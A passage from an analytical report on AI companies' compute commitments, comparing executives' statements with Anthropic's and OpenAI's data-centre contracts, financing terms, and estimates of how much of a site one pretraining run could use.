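C is fixed before customers arrive, so their demand changes t. If they need only $25 billion of computing, revenue falls to $75 billion and the company loses $25 billion, but $75 billion of computing is left for research. If they need $70 billion, the company makes a profit of $110 billion, but only $30 billion is left for research. Amodei called this a "hellish demand prediction problem".

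In a second example, Amodei described a model that costs $1 billion to train one year and might bring in $4 billion the next, when it needs $1 billion of inference. That leaves $2 billion after training and inference costs, but the company still loses money because it is spending $10 billion to train the next model. Amodei said the numbers were only illustrative, but his choice of a tenfold increase suggests that he regarded rapid growth in training spending as normal. He expected the growth to level off eventually, if only because the economy would run out of money to pay for it. He did not divide the $10 billion between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

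Amodei's reasons for limiting Anthropic's orders, including the risk of bankruptcy, were all about revenue. He thought customers might take a year or two to start paying for very capable AI once it arrived, or possibly five, though he doubted that. He believed Anthropic could still afford to order a lot because its business customers were less fickle than consumers and its margins gave it a buffer. In this explanation, he did not base the orders on how many chips a planned training run would need.

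Earlier in the interview, Patel asked what AI companies were now scaling. "We feel good about pre-training," Amodei said, adding that it was still producing gains. He saw the same pattern in reinforcement learning, across many kinds of task. Both fit what he calls the "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He had believed since 2017 that clever techniques matter little compared with a few basic ingredients, including raw computing power, plenty of varied data, long training, and an objective that keeps working as the scale increases. Such objectives include predicting text and succeeding at scored tasks. Someone with this view can order a large cluster first and decide later how to divide it between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

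Anthropic reserves a minimum amount of computing for developing models, even if that makes customers harder to serve, according to its finance chief, Krishna Rao. He discussed how he buys and allocates computing in Invest Like the Best's *Krishna Rao* (2026), a podcast episode of 13 May. According to Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, an automatic transcript of the episode, he listed three uses: developing models, speeding up the work of Anthropic's own staff, and serving customers. Anthropic keeps some computing for its staff's use of Claude, although that computing could otherwise bring in billions of dollars in revenue. Demand therefore decides the division only above a minimum, and Rao did not say how high that minimum is.

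He also showed why computing is hard to sort into training and inference. Reinforcement learning, he said, is basically inference in a sandbox with a reward function, so a model that runs more efficiently for customers is also cheaper to train. He said the needs that guide Anthropic's purchases include ordinary processors for reinforcement learning and the newest chips for training or running the best models. He expected the capacity Anthropic had just taken at Colossus 1 to help mainly with consumers and heavy individual users.

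When the interviewer asked how people at Anthropic talk about scaling laws, Rao said that during a pretraining run they compare the new model's error with its predecessor's, and that they can do the same for reinforcement learning. The interviewer then suggested that scaling laws showed no slowdown, and Rao agreed that this was fair for Anthropic. As finance chief, Rao was repeating what researchers had told him, and he was accepting the interviewer's wording. Still, his answer makes it unlikely that Anthropic had given up on pretraining by the spring of 2026.

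### The statements compared

The table sorts the twelve statements by the purposes each speaker gave. It does not cover statements by executives at xAI, Google or Microsoft.

| Speaker | Date | Audience | Purposes given | Pretraining named? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Hoeschele, OpenAI | May 2025 | Press | Training in general (scaling laws) | No | EnergyNow |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | July 2025 | Public | "Superintelligence" | No | Goldman |
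| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 23 Sep 2025 | Public | Inference, training in general, revenue | No | Altman |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 23 Sep 2025 | Reporters at Abilene | Customer demand | No | Goldman |
| OpenAI | Sep 2025 | US policymakers | National competition, the "Intelligence Age" | No | OpenAI |
| Chris Malone, OpenAI | Nov 2025 | Trade press | Training in general (scaling laws) | No | DCD |
| Keith Heyde, OpenAI | Nov 2025 | Trade press | Training in general, customers | No | DCD |
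| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 13 Feb 2026 | Podcast | Training in general, customers | Yes, but not as a site's purpose | Patel |
| Krishna Rao, Anthropic | 6 Apr 2026 | Customers, investors | Customer demand, "the frontier" | No | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | 29 Apr 2026 | Public | Customer demand, training in general | No | OpenAI |
| Krishna Rao, Anthropic | 13 May 2026 | Podcast on investing | Model development, internal use, customers | Yes, but not as a site's purpose | Sozai |
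| Sarah Friar, OpenAI | 31 Jul 2026 | Customers, investors | "Credible demand" | No | OpenAI |

Eight of the twelve statements mention customers or demand for AI, seven mention training or developing models, and five mention both. Zuckerberg's statement and the blueprint mention neither, only intelligence or national strength. Pretraining and reinforcement learning come up by name in the same two interviews. Only Rao connected reinforcement learning with a purchase, in his remark about ordinary processors. Hoeschele's statement could count as a third mention of pretraining, since the paper he credited was about it, but he was explaining where the idea came from.

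Executives had reasons to leave pretraining out of their public statements even if they believed in larger runs. Lenders and investors want to know how they will be repaid, and the answer is revenue from customers. Announcing plans for a much larger pretraining run would also reveal a company's research plans to its rivals. Most audiences would not know the term. Executives who believed in larger pretraining runs would therefore often have said the same things as those who did not, so their silence is only weak evidence of what they believed.

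What two of the speakers said depended on their audience. Altman gave reporters at Abilene one reason for the clusters, ChatGPT's users, but his essay of the same day gave two, inference and training. In Anthropic's April 2026 announcement, Rao said the new capacity would serve growth in customers while "enabling Claude to define the frontier of AI development". A month later, he told an interviewer who asked about trade-offs that model development has a protected minimum. Neither man contradicted himself, but both put more emphasis on customers in their shorter public statements, so someone who read only the announcements would underestimate how much the companies cared about training.

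Rao's remark about the minimum deserves more weight than most of the others because it could hurt Anthropic's business. He was telling business customers, who depend on Claude being available, that Anthropic would make serving them harder before it would cut model development below a certain level. He was also telling investors that the company gives up billions in possible revenue. An executive who wanted only to please either group would have kept quiet. Outsiders can't check the claim directly, but employees would know if it were false. The remark is evidence that Anthropic believes in training compute, but it doesn't distinguish pretraining from later stages of training.

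Heyde's remarks are also somewhat credible, since he was talking to a specialist publication about choices that cost money to reverse. Anyone who later sees the drawings for an OpenAI campus could check whether it has the backup power of a 99.9 per cent site. The claim about GPT-5.5 is specific too, but OpenAI made it in an article promoting Stargate. It is also unclear from the claim whether OpenAI pretrained the model at Abilene or only carried out later training there. By contrast, Amodei risked nothing by saying he felt good about pretraining. No outsider could test the statement, and Anthropic benefits if investors and recruits believe that its methods still work.

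### Sutskever's doubts

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a smaller company called Safe Superintelligence, has questioned both the value of scale and how much computing the large companies devote to research. In an interview of 25 November 2025, also with Patel, he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and predicted that an age of research would follow. He thought that models a hundred times larger in scale would be better, but that the increase would not transform what AI can do. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) also quotes him as saying that companies now "spend more compute on RL than on pre-training". He said he was relying on what people say on Twitter, which is poor evidence, and he had left OpenAI and could no longer see how it allocated its computing.

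Sutskever's other argument was about money. Safe Superintelligence has raised $3 billion, far less than its rivals. According to the summary in Web Directions' *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said its computing for research is still substantial once you account for what large companies spend on inference and operations. The principle is sound, and Amodei's account supports it, since large companies use much of their computing to serve customers. But the argument weakens as budgets grow. Amodei gave an example of $100 billion a year, meant for a year or two ahead. A company spending that much on computing and keeping only a tenth for research would have $10 billion worth of research computing every year, more than three times everything Safe Superintelligence has raised. Sutskever also had an interest in the claim, because investors and recruits might otherwise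 conclude that his company is too small to compete.

Amodei and Rao both said in the following months that scaling still worked for them, though neither mentioned Sutskever. All three could be right about how companies use their chips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company triples its training compute from 100 units to 300 while pretraining's share falls from 60 to 30 per cent. Reinforcement learning now takes more compute than pretraining, as Sutskever said, but pretraining has still grown from 60 units to 90.

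## How binding the commitments are, and who carries the risk

Amodei risked nothing when he said he felt good about pretraining. A signed contract is better evidence, because a company that has ordered too much computing may have to keep paying for it. How much the contract reveals depends on what the buyer would lose by being wrong:

loss = payments still owed − value of the capacity in its next best use

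If pretraining disappoints but customer demand does not, a company can still use its chips, whether rented or purchased, to serve customers. A strict contract is therefore good evidence that the buyer expected to need a lot of computing power, but much weaker evidence that it expected to need that power for pretraining.

### From announcement to ownership

An announcement is the least binding commitment. A company that drops an announced site loses some credibility but owes no rent. A letter of intent records what two companies hope to agree on, and normally either can walk away before they sign a final contract. Nvidia's September 2025 plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI began as a letter of intent, with the money to be invested as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems.

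A lease obliges the tenant to pay rent for a fixed period, so how binding it is depends more on the right to leave early than on the total rent. In a take-or-pay purchase, the buyer owes a minimum sum whether or not it uses the capacity. An owner has already paid for the equipment, often with borrowed money, and bears any fall in its value. But an owner can sell the site or rent it out, as SpaceX did with Colossus 1, so a long lease that the tenant can't end early can be more binding than ownership.

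Anthropic mostly rents. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

### What Anthropic has signed

Anthropic made the terms of its largest contracts public on 26 October 2026, in the prospectus for its share listing. Its third amendment to the document, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is dated 17 November. The table uses the October version, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

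| Supplier | Sum | Term | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (TPU leases) | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Only after a default |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach and does not correct it |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a similar breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only after a similar breach, or for capacity not delivered |
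| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as late delivery |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Partly: $34.9 billion depends on Lambda securing a building |
| AMD | Expected to exceed $20 billion | First capacity in 2027 | Only after a serious breach by AMD |
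| Google and other TPU providers | $125–150 billion (estimate) | Delivery 2028 to 2031 | Not stated |

Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are take-or-pay. In an earlier draft seen by Reuters, the company wrote that if it buys less than it promised, "we must pay Google the difference" (CNA, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*). Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google had risen to $121.3 billion by 2 November, bringing the total for all three to $276.2 billion. Sean (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic pays only as the cloud companies deliver. A supplier that builds late is therefore paid late.

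The SpaceXAI lease commits Anthropic to far less than its $120.5 billion ceiling. According to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, SpaceX first disclosed a price of about $1.25 billion a month, and later agreements raised it to about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered everything, which is expected in December 2026. If Anthropic gives notice as soon as it can, both agreements will end by about the end of June 2027. Even at the full price for all seven months from December to June, it would pay $21.7 billion, less than a fifth of the ceiling. SpaceX can leave on the same terms, so Anthropic cannot rely on having those chips for a training run in 2028.

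On 11 November, an account of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts circulated on X, claiming that the lease would not continue past mid-2027. Neither company confirmed it. Musk replied that SpaceX was willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reported that neither side was known to have given notice.

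Two of the smaller contracts may fall through because of the suppliers. By 19 November Lambda had missed a deadline for its building lease, which gave Anthropic the right to end the $34.9 billion part of that contract, and Nscale had not yet found the financing it needed, according to the analyst Nick Patience.

For its newest sites, Anthropic secures data-centre space early through a programme called Anthropic Direct, but puts off ordering the chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain", according to the filing quoted in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Some of its power contracts run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases. Land and electricity suit almost any use of AI, whereas the best chip depends more on the work. Anthropic therefore seems confident that it will need a great deal of computing but less sure what kind.

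Waiting has already cost Anthropic money. In the third quarter of 2026, demand exceeded its long-term capacity, and it bought $5.0 billion of computing on short contracts, at prices it described as significantly higher than those in its multi-year deals. In Abel and colleagues' model, buying early is more attractive when a company expects to pay more later. Muppidi and Huang report in *Future in motion* that the shortage had begun by late 2025, when the popularity of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, forced the company to limit free use and raise some prices. They describe the many deals that followed mostly as efforts to keep up with customers, although Anthropic also wrote that it needs computing to stay at the frontier.

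### Why the totals run from $518 billion to $900 billion

Newspapers have published at least five totals for Anthropic's commitments.

| Total | Where it comes from | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Reuters, from the confidential draft | Contracts with six suppliers |
| $542–567 billion | Fortune, from the October prospectus | $417 billion of agreements, plus $125–150 billion of later TPUs |
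| $782–807 billion | Tom's Hardware's own sum | Every line of the table of contracts above |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's amendment of 2 November | All purchase commitments and leases to 2045, without the later TPUs |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic's amendment of 10 November | The same, updated |

Reuters' figure is the sum of $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion for Broadcom, $84.5 billion for SpaceXAI and $20 billion for AMD. The first four make up 80 per cent of the total, the share Reuters described as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

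MarketWatch and the New York Times also reached $807 billion. The increase from $518 billion comes from three new items (up to $150 billion for later TPUs, $44.6 billion for Nscale and $41.3 billion for Lambda) and higher figures for three others ($36 billion more for SpaceXAI, $13.5 billion more for Microsoft and $3.4 billion more for Google). The later TPUs, about half of the increase, are an estimate of what Anthropic may take after 2028. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns against treating $807 billion as a fixed liability, because the total mixes minimums, ceilings and estimates. Fortune's range, which UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* repeats, includes the same uncertain TPUs.

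The November totals come from Anthropic and are higher partly because they include leases and purchases that the prospectus does not describe individually. Of the $895.4 billion, about $213.8 billion is subject to conditions, such as a supplier's financing, or to termination rights. The remaining $682 billion or so may not all be firm. Only $4.3 billion of the conditional amount falls due by September 2027, which is less than SpaceX charges for two months at full price, so Anthropic evidently did not count the cancellable months of that lease as conditional. It may have left those months out of the total.

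Anthropic expects $70.7 billion of its compute commitments to fall due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. Customers who pay by use provided 79 per cent of revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Many of them can cut back at any time, but Anthropic must still pay its suppliers, a mismatch that The Indian Express (2026) also notes.

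At the end of September Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, and its share sale in November raised about $81.3 billion. It could pay next year's bill without any growth in sales, but it would need a large increase to pay its commitments to 2030. In February Amodei said he was buying an amount that the company could survive if growth came late. The contracts signed since then leave the company with less margin for late growth, although revenue has also grown several times over.

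A company's promise to pay is only as good as its ability to pay. If Anthropic failed, its shareholders could lose no more than their investment, and suppliers and lenders would bear the remaining losses. Beyond a certain point, a larger contract therefore mostly increases what suppliers could lose, rather than what shareholders could lose.

### OpenAI's cancelled sites

In April 2026 OpenAI claimed to have reached 10 gigawatts of computing capacity in the United States, a target it had set for 2029. It had contracted 3 gigawatts in the previous 90 days, including 2 from Amazon, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. Only Stargate's Abilene site was operating at the time, so most of the 10 gigawatts were contracts and plans. OpenAI filed confidentially for its own stock market listing, and outsiders know much less about its rights to leave its computing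 contracts than about Anthropic's.

OpenAI also turned down the expansion of Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts, paused a British project because of energy costs and dropped a site in Norway. Evidently it could leave announced projects cheaply, or had not yet signed anything binding.

OpenAI seems to have wanted a large amount of computing and to have cared less about where it was. A company losing faith in AI would cancel sites, but it would be unlikely to contract 3 gigawatts elsewhere within three months. The choice to place Abilene's extra capacity elsewhere is also evidence against a plan for one training run that needed 2.1 gigawatts in a single place, but this evidence is weak because fast links might let OpenAI spread a run over several sites.

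Oracle owns the chips at Abilene and rents their computing capacity to OpenAI. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would have to find another customer for it.

### When suppliers pay their customers

Many of Anthropic's suppliers also finance it. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon had invested about $8 billion by 2025, put in another $5 billion in 2026 and promised up to $20 billion more. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that Microsoft and Nvidia pledged a combined investment of up to $15 billion in November 2025, when Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares. At the listing, Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the partners in a separate $26 billion share sale.

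Broadcom's support goes further. On 26 October Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone announced $63 billion of financing for a new company that will buy Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers the difference between 72.5 per cent of the outstanding amount and what the equipment sells for, as UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* explains. Suppose $40 billion is outstanding and the equipment sells for $15 billion. Then

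Broadcom pays 0.725 × $40 billion − $15 billion = $14 billion

and the lenders lose the remaining $11 billion. Broadcom's greatest possible loss on the deal is about $43 billion. An earlier company of the same kind has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

Anthropic can also cover lease payments by giving Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Broadcom would in effect be lending Anthropic the rent for chips that Broadcom had sold. The notes carry 9 per cent interest, or 13 per cent if Anthropic misses revenue conditions, in which case Broadcom may convert them at a 15 per cent discount to the share price.

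A sceptic can argue that the spending reflects the sellers' hopes. A chip company with money to spare may finance a customer to win an order away from Nvidia, whatever the customer thinks about training. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, believes Broadcom needs such arrangements because Nvidia also helps some large buyers get financing. The objection was strongest in 2023, when Amazon and Google agreed to invest a combined $6 billion in Anthropic, which then spent much of the money on their cloud services.

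It is weaker today. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's customers paid it $17.0 billion, which covered its $9.9 billion computing bill, although other costs still left it with an operating loss. The suppliers' help is also smaller than what Anthropic owes them, and Anthropic has to find the rest. Amazon is providing at most $25 billion in new money, while Anthropic must buy at least $110 billion from it, and the Broadcom notes could cover about a quarter of the $161.2 billion in rent.

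The guarantees protect the lenders, but Anthropic still has to meet its own obligations. They allow it to borrow more than lenders would otherwise risk, and some of its orders would probably have been smaller without them. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA noted that TPUs would be harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's chips, because fewer companies use them. The TPU leases are therefore among Anthropic's most costly contracts if it has misjudged how much computing power it needs. The SpaceXAI lease is among the least costly in that case, because it is for Nvidia chips and allows an early exit.

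The sellers take a risk too, because they have to build or buy the capacity before they can charge for it (Observer, *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand*, 2026). Like Oracle in New Mexico, they can take that risk without having a view on pretraining.

### Ten-year contracts and single training runs

Anthropic's contract with Amazon lasts ten years, which is long enough for many pretraining runs of weeks or months each, on several generations of chips. The prospects of a model that the company will train in 2027 can't justify payments due in 2035. If that model disappoints, Anthropic will still owe most of the money, since about half of its total commitments fall after 2030.

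A company could sign such a contract because it expects each new model to need a larger pretraining run than the last. It could equally expect to do more reinforcement learning or serve more customers. Anthropic's filing divides its past computing costs between research and serving customers, but no set share of its minimum payments to Google and Amazon is for training.

The SpaceXAI lease is the only large contract that Anthropic could have signed for a single training run and then left, though Rao expected the first part of the lease to help mainly with serving customers.

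## How much of a gigawatt one pretraining run could use

A pretraining run lasts for months, while most of these contracts last for years. How much of a site one run could occupy depends on the size of the run, which follows from four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Abilene has about 400,000 chips. Suppose that all of them are GB200s, that each can perform 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and that a run achieves 40 per cent of that speed for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The total is

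400,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That is about 165 times the 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. It is also seven times the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP estimated for xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI still listed in July 2026 as the largest known training run.

The comparison with GPT-4.5 is less certain. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the American electricity research institute EPRI wrote with Epoch AI, puts GPT-4.5 at roughly 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, because OpenAI described it as a new order of magnitude of compute. A list from Epoch AI gives only 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, inferred from the model's test scores by a method that is typically wrong by a factor of about two. A run on the whole of Abilene would therefore use between 17 and 54 times as much compute as GPT-4.5's.

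### Checking the inputs

The chip speed used above, 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, matches the speed SemiAnalysis lists for a chip that carries out every operation, as pretraining normally requires. Nvidia's specifications list 360 × 10¹⁵ for a rack of 72 GPUs, or 5 × 10¹⁵ for each, because they count operations the chip can skip when half of the numbers in a calculation are zero. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists a GB200's power needs as about 2,090 watts, so the site's 824 MW of IT power is roughly enough for 400,000 chips.

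The 40 per cent utilisation is slightly optimistic, since EPRI gives 30 to 40 per cent as typical. A hundred days is an ordinary length for a training run. GPT-4 reportedly took 90 to 100 days, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 90, and Grok 3 may have taken 120. Companies could train for longer, but EPRI cites an upper limit of 14 or 15 months. Beyond that, a rival who started later with better chips and methods would finish at the same time with a better model.

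The largest uncertainty is the number format. Chips work faster on less precise numbers. A GB200's speed doubles to 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second when it moves from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, and doubles again at 4 bits. In August 2025 EPRI wrote that developers had trained most recent models in 16-bit numbers but would probably switch to 8-bit soon. Epoch AI believes most have now done so. The speedup in practice may be less than double, because lower precision can make training less accurate or reduce utilisation.

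| Number format | Utilisation | Length of run | Training compute on 400,000 GB200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 30% | 100 days | 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 16-bit | 40% | 100 days | 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 8-bit | 30% | 100 days | 5.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 8-bit | 40% | 100 days | 6.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 8-bit | 40% | 200 days | 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

Even the lowest of these is about five times the estimate for Grok 4.

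### The model and its training data

A larger run needs a larger model, more text, or both. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and call a model's weights parameters. For an ordinary model,

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Each token takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. A common rule of thumb, from experiments at DeepMind in 2022, is that a model makes the best use of its training compute with about 20 tokens per parameter. The formula then becomes

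training compute ≈ 120 × parameters²

For 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, this gives about 5.4 trillion parameters and 107 trillion tokens. Rough estimates put the distinct data available for pretraining at 200 to 250 trillion tokens, so the run would need about half of it. EPRI expected text to last several more years at the current rate of growth, and noted that developers could also train on video, images and audio.

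Most of the largest models now have a different design, called mixture of experts. They consist partly of many smaller networks and use only a few of them for each token. Only the parameters in use count in the formula, so a developer can make the whole model much larger without increasing the computation per token. But these models need more text for each active parameter. Tripling the 40 tokens per parameter for a model like Llama 3.1 405B gives a rough estimate of 120 per active parameter. If the model uses an eighth of its parameters at a time, the same run would suit 2.2 trillion active parameters, 17.5 trillion in total, and 263 trillion tokens, slightly more than all the distinct data in the rough estimates.

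Developers can train on the same data more than once. In published experiments on much smaller models, up to about four passes over the same text worked nearly as well as new text, and further passes added little. With four passes, the mixture-of-experts model would need only 66 trillion distinct tokens. A shortage of data therefore probably wouldn't prevent a run on the whole of Abilene, although good text is scarcer.

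Lower precision makes the shortage worse, because it speeds up the chips without adding any text. With 8-bit numbers, the ordinary model would need about 152 trillion tokens and the mixture-of-experts model about 372 trillion. Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026) projects that data will run short by 2028. It compares a 2026 model trained with 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, for which there is enough data, with a 2028 model trained with 2 × 10²⁸, which would need 4.5 times as much data as is available. The 2028 run uses 15 times as much computing, and its model uses a smaller share of its parameters at a time, which should raise the effective increase to 30 times. The data shortage may bring that closer to 20 times.

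The computers that run a model for customers can also limit its size. At one byte per parameter, a model with 17.5 trillion parameters takes up 17.5 terabytes, but Nvidia lists only 13.4 terabytes of fast memory for the 72 GPUs in a GB200 rack. An AI company could store the parameters in half the space or spread the model over several racks, but links between racks are slower than those inside one. Nesov expects that until 2028 or 2029, Nvidia's systems will remain behind its competitors' at serving models with tens of trillions of parameters.

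The cost of serving large models may already have held back pretraining. According to *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, were probably the first models since GPT-4 that developers made notably larger while also using the other techniques of their time. Their size probably suited 2024 clusters of about 100,000 H100s. A company might therefore have enough chips for a very large run but postpone it because the finished model would be too expensive to serve. The absence of such a run is thus only weak evidence that the company has stopped believing in larger pretraining.

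### The share of a site's year

Most runs need not fill a site. Suppose that a company has 450,000 chips on one campus and uses 100,000 of them for a 100-day pretraining run. The run takes up

(100,000 ÷ 450,000) × (100 ÷ 365) ≈ 6%

of the site's capacity for the year. This would not be a small run. On GB200s at 40 per cent utilisation, it would come to 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP with 16-bit numbers, or 1.7 × 10²⁷ with 8-bit numbers, and even the lower figure is more than the estimate for Grok 4.

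Even if the company used every chip for the 100 days, the run would take up only 27 per cent of the site's capacity for the year. A company with complete faith in pretraining would therefore still need other work for most of that capacity. It could do several large runs in a row, but it would need time between them to study the results and prepare the next run. It would also want to experiment, do reinforcement learning and serve customers. EPRI thinks companies are unlikely to leave training clusters idle, given what they cost. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the industry's power was split roughly equally between training, experiments and inference.

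A company that believes in larger pretraining runs still has a reason to want the whole site at once, because its runs finish sooner. The run of 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would take 400 days on 100,000 chips, which is close to the length at which a run started later would overtake it. On 400,000 chips it takes 100 days. A company that mainly serves customers gets no comparable benefit from having all its chips in one place, since copies of a model can run anywhere. The company that believes in larger runs pays for a large site so that it can use all of it for pretraining for a few months of the year, and it rents the site out or uses it for other work the rest of the time. So the size of a site can be good evidence of the largest run its owner wanted to be able to do, while being poor evidence of how much computing the owner planned to use for pretraining.

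EPRI makes the same point about the campus Amazon is building for Anthropic. The campus will reportedly be able to support a single enormous training run, but Amazon may use it for smaller models or inference if runs of that size prove unnecessary. According to the paper, some companies will probably keep the option of such a run open by building larger sites than they need.

A company can also use a lot of compute to develop a model whose final training run is small. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates that OpenAI's final training run for GPT-5 was smaller than the one for the earlier model. But OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. OpenAI could have been less enthusiastic about large final runs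 in 2025 and still wanted far more chips for research.

### Forecasts of the largest runs

EPRI forecasts the power that the largest runs will need with a formula:

growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in energy efficiency)

If each year training compute grows fourfold, runs become 26 per cent longer and chips become 40 per cent more efficient, the power a run needs grows to about 2.3 times its previous level, or 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4). The paper assumes that runs will lengthen more slowly in future and projects that power will grow 2.2 to 2.9 times a year. Starting from about 100 MW in early 2025, the largest run would need 1 to 2 gigawatts by 2028 and 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030.

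The assumption about length matters because longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. Epoch thinks runs may stop getting longer around 2027. Companies would then have to use more chips at once or accept slower growth in compute. EPRI's higher forecasts assume they will use more chips. The paper doesn't model whether power companies could supply that much electricity.

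Vladimir Nesov reached a lower forecast in autumn 2025, after OpenAI and Nvidia announced their plan for 10 gigawatts. He pointed out that this was the total for all of OpenAI's data centres, not a single cluster as some readers had thought, and that most of the capacity would go to inference and smaller experiments. By his estimates, the largest training systems needed 22 MW in 2022, 150 MW in 2024 and 900 MW in 2026, about six times as much power every two years. On that trend, a system in 2028 would need about 5 gigawatts, but he expected only about 2 because the announced sites were too small and OpenAI's planned spending was too low.

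The two forecasts nearly agree on 2028, although one describes steady growth and the other a slowdown. EPRI starts from the runs behind already released models, and Nesov starts from the clusters under construction. His starting point is higher because companies can take a year or more to turn a new cluster into a released model.

Building plans from 2026 support Nesov's forecast. The largest sites planned for 2028 would have about 2 gigawatts each, except Meta's Hyperion, which was announced at 5 gigawatts but which Epoch AI expects to have far less by then. Epoch also expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's research updates.

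It is harder to check how much power actual runs have used. EPRI's growth rates imply that the largest run in mid-2026 would use roughly 330 to 490 MW. *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates about 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos and for an OpenAI model code-named Spud. It assumes that 300 MW of chips ran for three months at 40 per cent utilisation, which gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The 300 MW is close to EPRI's range, but it is an assumption, and neither figure is based on a measurement of an actual run.

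In September 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters whether anyone would train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. If the estimates for Mythos and Spud are right, someone probably has. But by those estimates, the largest run is only two or three times the size of Grok 4's, which came about a year earlier, while the long-run trend is growth of four or five times a year. Pretraining runs have therefore probably continued to grow since GPT-4.5, though perhaps more slowly than before.

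The sites have grown faster than the runs. Abilene has nearly three times the power that a 300 MW run would need. Nesov considers it possible that Anthropic and OpenAI will each have 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027. A 100-day run on a 2-gigawatt system would then use about 5 per cent of either company's capacity over a year.

Nesov also argued that a company planning a much larger pretraining run should want larger individual sites, because these leave it free to try unusual kinds of training. OpenAI was spreading its capacity over many sites instead, so he inferred that it had no such plan for the time being, except perhaps for reinforcement learning. This inference is weak if fast links can spread one run over several campuses, and so is the inference from OpenAI's decision to turn down the expansion of Abilene.

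## What site layout and network links suggest about intended use

Whether one pretraining run could span OpenAI's scattered campuses depends on how much data the campuses would have to exchange, how often, and how much delay the run can tolerate.

### One synchronous update

Developers usually pretrain large models synchronously, meaning every chip finishes one update of the weights before any chip starts the next. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) reports that developers had trained all the leading models this way as of September 2024.

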